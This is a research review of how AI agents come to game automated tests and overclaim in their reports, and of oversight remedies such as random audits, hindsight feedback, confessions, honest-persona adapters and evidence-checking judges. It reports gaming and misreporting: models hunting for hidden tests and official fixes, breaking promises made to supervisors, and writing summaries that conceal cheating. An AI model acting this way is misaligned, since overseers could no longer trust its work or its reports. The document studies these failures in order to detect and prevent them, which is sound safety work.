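Much agent training involves no rater, because automatic tests decide the reward. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) examined how models behave when such tests are hard to pass honestly. Gui gave them unseen software problems in an environment where the answer couldn't leak, but nearly every model still looked for it. Models searched the project's history for the official fix, then the underlying storage of Git (the version-control system), and then the whole file system for a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answer.

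That would explain cheating even if no human or model was fooled. It explains false reports less easily, because a test gives the same reward whatever the agent writes afterwards. In Li and colleagues' SearchQA experiment, where the reward ignored the source statement, the trained agents nearly always used the forbidden tool but mostly admitted it. Greenblatt also sees the most overselling on tasks that automatic tests can't grade.

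Cheating on tests might still spread into a broader habit of pleasing graders. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary versions of two open models with versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. They measured how far each model's coding style shifted towards the style it believed a grader preferred. The shift was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15. Neither coding style was better, so the models trained to cheat had become more responsive to graders in a matter unrelated to cheating.

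Smyth and colleagues raise another possibility that doesn't require a flawed grader. If every training task is easy enough that the agent always does the work it reports, training would reward an agent that aims to finish and one that aims to say it has finished equally. The second agent would make its first false claim only after release, when it met a tedious or hard task. A developer could check for this by looking for false claims in its training records. OpenAI's explanation for o3 suggests that, at least in that case, misleading attempts had already earned rewards during training.

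### What models believe about graders

If an agent has learned to satisfy graders, its honesty should depend on what it thinks they reward. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this on partly trained versions of o3 that had received no safety training. They trained each version further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, until it absorbed a belief about what the grader prefers. They didn't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and behave accordingly.

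Some copies learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. Others learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
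|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was also much more sensitive than the early one in a second task, which tempted it to falsify reports to a regulator. In one run of the promise task, the late version recalled that the leaders would treat a broken promise as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, and it made the promise and broke it.

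These figures show that the grader's influence grew during training, but not that training made the model less honest overall. Before reading any documents, the early version broke its promise more often than it did after reading them in either condition. Across 14 coding tasks, the grader's preferences on coding style also gained influence as training went on, while the balance between users, company leaders and an invented EU law changed much less. So the later versions hadn't just become better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

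Neither forgetting nor imitation would make a model's honesty depend on the grader in this way. But the grader in the documents scored code automatically, so the result is as much evidence that models game tests as that they write misleading reports for a rater.

Other researchers have used instructions to change what models believe about grading, and one of these experiments comes close to comparing grading on reports with grading on trajectories. GPT-OSS-120B had to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 in 15 guesses, with hints that were wrong 30% of the time. The rules forbade cheating, but a file on the system contained the answer. When the grade depended only on the final answer, the model cheated in 41 of 98 runs. When it also had to submit a summary that would count towards the grade, it cheated in 50 of 89 runs, and 46 of those 50 summaries described a legitimate search without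 mentioning the file. When the researchers told it that a grader would review all its commands, cheating fell significantly.

The same researchers found cases where oversight made no difference. They asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to make a dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds without changing its appearance, while the automatic test for both requirements was out of service. In one run, the model met the speed target by spoiling the appearance and submitted the result as a success. The researchers replayed this run from just before the decision. A notice that the test was working again stopped the false submissions, but a notice that it was still out of service had little effect.

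In another run, unreliable timings let the model convince itself, through rough calculations, that its code was fast enough. From that point, it submitted the work in 73 of 96 replays without the notice and in 55 of 57 with it. A model that expects to pass has no reason to avoid the test, so this false claim looks more like wishful thinking than an attempt to fool a grader.

The models' private reasoning often doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. Before writing a misleading report, a model might reason only that it should now summarise its work. It could reason this way whether raters had reinforced the habit of overclaiming or the model had copied it from people.

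### A direct test

These experiments change what a finished or partly trained model believes. None of them compares an agent trained on ratings of its reports with the same agent trained on ratings of its full trajectories. Smyth and colleagues' benchmark also isn't meant to test whether rating pressure causes overclaiming.

To test this, researchers could train two copies of one model with the same tasks, length limits and number of ratings. One copy's rater would read only the final report, while the other's would also see the trajectory. The researchers would then give both copies new tasks and compare their reports with the records of what they did. If false claims rose only in the copy rated on its reports alone, that way of rating would be the likely cause. If they rose equally in both, a shared feature of the training, such as the length limits, would be a better explanation. A third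 copy trained only on automatic tests would show whether overclaiming can arise without a rater.

Li and colleagues' comparison of training with and without a monitor comes close to this experiment, but their monitor added a penalty for deception as well as seeing more. The second rater would also have to use the trajectory it was given. The step-checking judge in Mohammadi's study was given every step but still missed most of the false sentences added to the agent's replies. With a judge like that, both agents might learn to overclaim, and the experiment would wrongly suggest that what the rater sees doesn't matter.

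## What helps besides reading every step?

A developer who can't have someone read every trajectory can still change what raters see, what they believe, or what the agent is rewarded for. Modelling the rater's beliefs changes only how the developer interprets the ratings. Most other remedies add a little information from an auditor, later events, the system's records or the agent.

### Random audits

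Audits change what the agent is rewarded for. The rater still reads only the report, but an auditor checks a random share of reports against the full record, and the developer penalises any false claim the auditor finds.

In the earlier example of an agent that can always claim success, a claim of success scored 0.8 and an admission of failure scored 0, so lying always paid. Now suppose the developer audits a share a of the reports and scores a false claim at −k if the auditor catches it. An agent that has failed can expect

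(1 − a) × 0.8 − a × k

from claiming success. Admitting failure scores better when this is negative, which means

a > 0.8/(0.8 + k)

A harsher penalty reduces how much the developer must read. The developer must audit more than 44% of reports if k is 1, but 17% is enough if k is 4.

Audits can motivate the agent to work before they motivate it to be honest. The table uses the earlier agent, which succeeds 60% of the time when it works, and sets k to 1. A true claim scores 0.8 with or without an audit.

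| Policy | No audits | 20% audited | 50% audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and report honestly | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Work and always claim success | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Claim success without working | 0.80 | 0.44 | −0.10 |

At 20%, lying after a failure still pays, but an agent that lies now scores higher if it also tries to do the task.

These figures assume that the auditor never makes a mistake. When Yang and colleagues simply asked a model to find unfaithful claims, it caught about 60% of them. With an auditor like that, the required audit rate rises from 44% to 74% when k is 1, and from 17% to 28% when k is 4. An auditor who caught fewer than 44% of false claims couldn't make honesty the better strategy when k is 1, even by checking every report.

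Raising the penalty can lead an agent that is unsure of its result to report failure when it has probably succeeded. With half of reports audited and k at 4, a false claim of success scores −1.6 on average, so an agent that is 60% confident it succeeded does better by saying it failed.

The closest experimental evidence concerns a related choice between a checked answer and an unchecked one. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether a Python function was correct. The answer "correct" always earned b, without any check. The answer "buggy" earned r, but only if the model supplied an input on which the function failed. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always pays. If the model finds a valid failing input with probability p, comparing average payoffs predicts that honesty survives when

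p × r > b

For one code model, p started at 0.735, so the reward for the checked answer had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest answer at most 20% of the time when a bluff was available. No run above the threshold collapsed.

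Below the threshold, the outcome also depended on whether the reward tracked the quality of the work. In one set of logic puzzles, with p × r at 95% of b, all four runs with a real checker recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty. Four other runs collapsed when the honest answer received a random reward with the same starting average, regardless of its quality.

Timing mattered too. On harder puzzles, three runs that began with a high reward for checked answers stayed at least 67% honest after that reward was cut to 92% of the threshold. The same model trained with the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest, and was at most 47% honest after 160 steps. This suggests auditing heavily early in training and less later, although the experiment didn't involve audits or reports.

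Rewarding the honest answer too much also backfired. When p × r was three times b, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Similarly, an agent might learn to report failures that didn't happen if its developer punished false claims too severely.

### A few careful ratings among many cheap ones

An audit also produces a rating from someone who has seen the trajectory, and the developer can use that rating to train the reward model. The developer then has to divide the budget between these ratings and cheaper ones based on reports alone.

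Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to split a budget between correct and unreliable labels for simple yes-or-no language tasks. They priced a correct label at $1 and an unreliable one, produced by a small language model, at $0.10. They then trained a larger model on the unreliable labels first and the correct ones second. Buying only unreliable labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, and buying only correct labels worked best from $1,024 upwards. Between $256 and $512, a mixture did better than either alone, because the model had learned most of what it could from the unreliable labels but the developer couldn't afford enough correct ones to replace them.

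Choosing which examples to label carefully can also help. At a budget of about $256, buying costly labels for the examples on which the partly trained model was least certain raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. For agents, that would mean auditing the reports that the reward model scores with the least certainty. But the reward model may score a convincing false report with confidence, so some audits should remain random.

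The savings may not carry over to agent reports. An agent trained on ratings of its reports alone shifts towards reports that raters misjudge, whereas the small model's mistakes weren't attempts to raise anyone's score. Reading a long trajectory can also cost far more than ten times as much as reading its report.

The benefit also depends on the reward model's input. If it is given only reports, it must score two identical reports the same, even if one is true and the other false. Careful ratings can then correct the score it gives such reports on average, much as they would correct a rater's beliefs. If it is also given trajectories, it can learn which actions a careful rater objects to and apply what it learned to runs that nobody has audited.

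### Feedback after the consequences

Raters who wait for the outcome can judge what happened instead of what the agent led them to expect. *RLHS* tests this with chatbots that advise customers choosing among three products. The chatbots know every product's features, but the customers have to ask about them.

In the ordinary version of the training, a language model playing the customer compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In the hindsight version, the model first decided what the customer would buy and simulated the outcome, such as whether a television had the required 8K resolution, and then compared the conversations. Raising the customer's hopes doesn't improve the chatbot's rating if the rating comes after the outcome. The simulation can contain errors, as long as the chatbot's words can't influence them.

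The researchers then had 200 people use the trained chatbots in ten shopping scenarios, with half the participants assigned to each version. They measured true utility on a scale where an unsuitable purchase scores −1, no purchase scores 0 and the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
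| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally at first, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better one. The participants were real people, but the ratings used in training came from a language model.

A shopping outcome is also easier to simulate than a coding outcome. The customer has one stated requirement, which the product either meets or doesn't, while a deleted test may cause no visible trouble for months. If a simulator predicted a program's future from the agent's report, any false claims in the report would carry over into the prediction. To avoid this, the simulator would need the files themselves, or the developer would have to run the program and wait. *RLHS* acknowledges that processes with many stages may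 need more elaborate simulations.

### A separately rewarded account

The developer can also ask the agent for a second message, a confession, and reward that message only for honesty. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write confessions after their main answers. According to *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), the reward for these confessions didn't depend on how well the model had done the task, and the models left out little of their misbehaviour.

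Suppose a false claim of success earns a reward of 0.8, and an honest second message earns another 0.2. An agent that has failed earns 1 by lying in the report and then confessing, but only 0.2 by being honest in both. The developer learns the truth, but the agent still has a reason to mislead anyone who reads only the report. If the developer responds to confessions by taking back the 0.8, confessing loses the agent more reward than it gains, so the agent has a reason not to confess.

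Someone also has to judge whether the confession is honest, and a grader who saw only the confession would be in the same position as a rater who sees only the report. Confession training also depends on models recognising their own defects, as Li and colleagues point out, so even a good grader can't make an agent confess to something it hasn't noticed. Li and colleagues instead trained a monitor to read every trajectory.

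Dietz and colleagues separate the two messages further. They train an "honest persona" in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter stays off while the model does its task, so training it can't change the model's normal behaviour. The developer then switches it on and asks for a review of the answer. They trained the adapter on 28,321 examples covering 11 topics, such as flattery and made-up statistics, with reviews written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

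They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.3 that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. One bias favoured answers that mention the populations of countries.

| Reviewer | Bad answers detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3, reading the answers | 46.1% | 98.3% |
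| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The persona's reviews often named the bias that the model had exploited, which a reader couldn't have known from the answer alone. But the researchers trained each version only once and reported the best of several review instructions. They also tested single answers, half of which were bad. If only 2% of answers were bad, about 70% of the alarms would be false at the same error rates.

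The most accurate version has to process the whole conversation again with the adapter on, which would take a lot of compute for a long trajectory. A version that reuses the model's earlier computation averaged only 85% to 87% accuracy across bad and clean answers.

### Checking claims against records

Another remedy is to show the judge evidence looked up for specific claims. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a judge that grades an agent's work against a list of criteria. An investigating model searches the trajectory and the final state of the system a small piece at a time. When it finds something relevant, it writes a claim and cites the source. A separate checker looks up the source. It checks exact values mechanically and gives other claims to a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage. Sauron accepts a verdict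 only if claims that pass this check support it.

In one example, an agent told a user that it had updated a budget report. The saved report listed the user's Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data the agent had retrieved listed $1,832.48. A judge has to compare the two records to find the error.

Sanayei and colleagues tested the system on 637 pairs of runs, each a correct run and a copy with a planted fault. All the judges used the same underlying model.

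| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard judge, response only | 51% | 68% | $0.02 |
| Standard judge, full trajectory | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |

Looking up selected evidence was cheaper and more accurate than giving the standard judge the full trajectory. On 100 ordinary assistant tasks, Sauron caught 97% of the criteria that people had marked as unmet, at a cost of about $3 per task. But all the runs came from one model working as a personal assistant, and Sanayei and colleagues haven't used Sauron's verdicts as a training reward. They warn that text the agent leaves in the records could still mislead the checking models.

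A developer can also make the agent create a better record as it works. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that blocks a command until the agent declares the command's type, such as gathering information or changing files, and gives a reason. The system then records which files changed and checks whether the changes match the declared type.

Researchers tested two open models on tasks whose unit tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Agents cheated in 49 of 400 completed runs, and the journal exposed 44 of these. The agents' own stated reasons revealed all 44, while the mechanical comparison found a contradiction in only three. Agents mostly cheated by editing code with a file tool, and the system assigns the type for that tool itself, so the comparison had no contradiction to find.

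The high exposure rate therefore depends on the agents giving candid reasons, and nothing in the experiment rewarded them for hiding their intentions. If raters scored these journals during training, agents could learn to write reasons that sound more innocent. They might also take whatever steps raters expect, as Prat's experts do when an employer watches their decisions.

### Claims that records can't settle

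A log can settle a claim only if it preserves the facts on which the claim depends. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, define this condition precisely. Evidence is sufficient for a claim c if, for any two possible runs τ₁ and τ₂,

φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) implies c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

Here φ(τ) is the evidence that remains from run τ, and c(τ) is whether the claim is true of that run. If repairing a test and deleting it could leave the same log, the log isn't enough to verify the claim "I repaired the test", however carefully a judge reads it.

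Zhu and Chang also distinguish sufficiency from coverage, meaning that the records include every run they should. An agent that runs 20 checks and reports the five that passed may have sufficient evidence for each of those five. To reveal the other 15, the system must log each check before its result is known. In one trial, Zhu and Chang registered 30 simulated sales in advance. When they withheld the final record of one sale, their verifier reported that it couldn't confirm coverage. The extra record-keeping took 0.021% of the time spent running the models.

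Logs of an agent's actions can't prove claims about intent or about facts outside the system. For example, a log can show that an agent sent an email but not that the recipient's address was correct, or that the agent deleted a file but not that it did so by accident.

Even ordinary technical claims can be impossible to settle afterwards. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 disputed claims into categories, but for another 56, the records didn't show enough about the state of the work to establish what was wrong. Repeating the work can sometimes supply the missing evidence. For papers written by agents, *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a reviewer that runs the accompanying code and compares the results with the paper's claims. This works only if the code and its environment still exist.

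Checking claims can also encourage agents to make fewer of them. Yang and colleagues suggest testing a scoring system on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same score for the task, but the accurate report should get the highest score for reporting. They also warn that an agent trained against an imperfect claim detector may learn to evade it. Sauron is less vulnerable to omissions because it starts from a list of criteria instead of the agent's claims, but only if the list includes the omitted item.

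### Asking the agent what it knows

The rater could ask the agent, which can often answer questions about what its report leaves out. Xu and colleagues put their questions about software repairs to copies of the agents that had made them. The copies scored 93.6%, compared with 52.0% for the reader who had only the reports.

Asking a few questions takes much less time than reading a trajectory, but these questions came from a model that had already seen the agent's full record. A supervisor who doesn't know about a failed attempt may not think to ask about it. The agents also had no particular reason to lie. If a developer used raters' opinions of the answers as a reward, training would favor answers that raters like, whether or not they are true, as it does with final summaries.

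This leads to a problem that Christiano and colleagues called eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. Suppose a developer trains an agent to answer questions by rewarding answers that raters believe. The agent can score well either by saying what is true or by predicting what the rater believes and saying that. Whenever the rater knows the truth, both methods give the same answer, so the feedback can't distinguish them. They differ when the rater is mistaken, which is when the developer most needs an honest answer. More feedback from the same raters doesn't help, just as more ratings of reports can't rule out the observed return.

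One approach is to examine the agent's internal activity instead of its answers. A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples with known answers, that reads a fact from a network's internal numbers. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to a model, then trained the model on logic puzzles with a reward that taught it to bluff. After the model's honesty collapsed, the probe could still read the correct answer from the model's internal activity.

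The honest persona shows that a model can also put such information into words. Dietz and colleagues trained it without any examples of the invented biases it later revealed. For one version, they also left out all topics related to exploiting rewards, and that version still detected 96.3% of bad answers.

Neither result solves the general problem, because the researchers in both experiments knew the right answers and so could tell when the method worked. Dietz and colleagues note that they can't observe what a model was thinking, so they kept only training examples in which they could reliably tell that it had misbehaved. Developers would most like to use these methods on questions whose answers nobody can check, but there a persona that had learned to repeat a reviewer's opinion would look just as honest as one that told the truth.

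### Seeing everything without understanding it

All these remedies depend on someone recognising what matters in the evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this when given the relevant material. In one example, an agent changes a program's scoring of answers from requiring an exact match to accepting a similar meaning. The scores no longer mean the same thing, even though the existing tests still pass and the new code is there to read.

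Part of Sun and colleagues' benchmark uses 100 real coding sessions in which a developer later objected to something the agent had decided. Eight models read each session up to that point and had to identify the decision that the developer should check. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.26 and 0.51. Sun and colleagues then organised the same material into groups of related requests, actions and responses. This helped most of the models, but the highest score was only 0.52.

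A person who reads all 300 steps of a task can overlook such a decision too. If the decision makes the work look better than it is, they will reward it with a higher rating, just as someone who read only the final report would.
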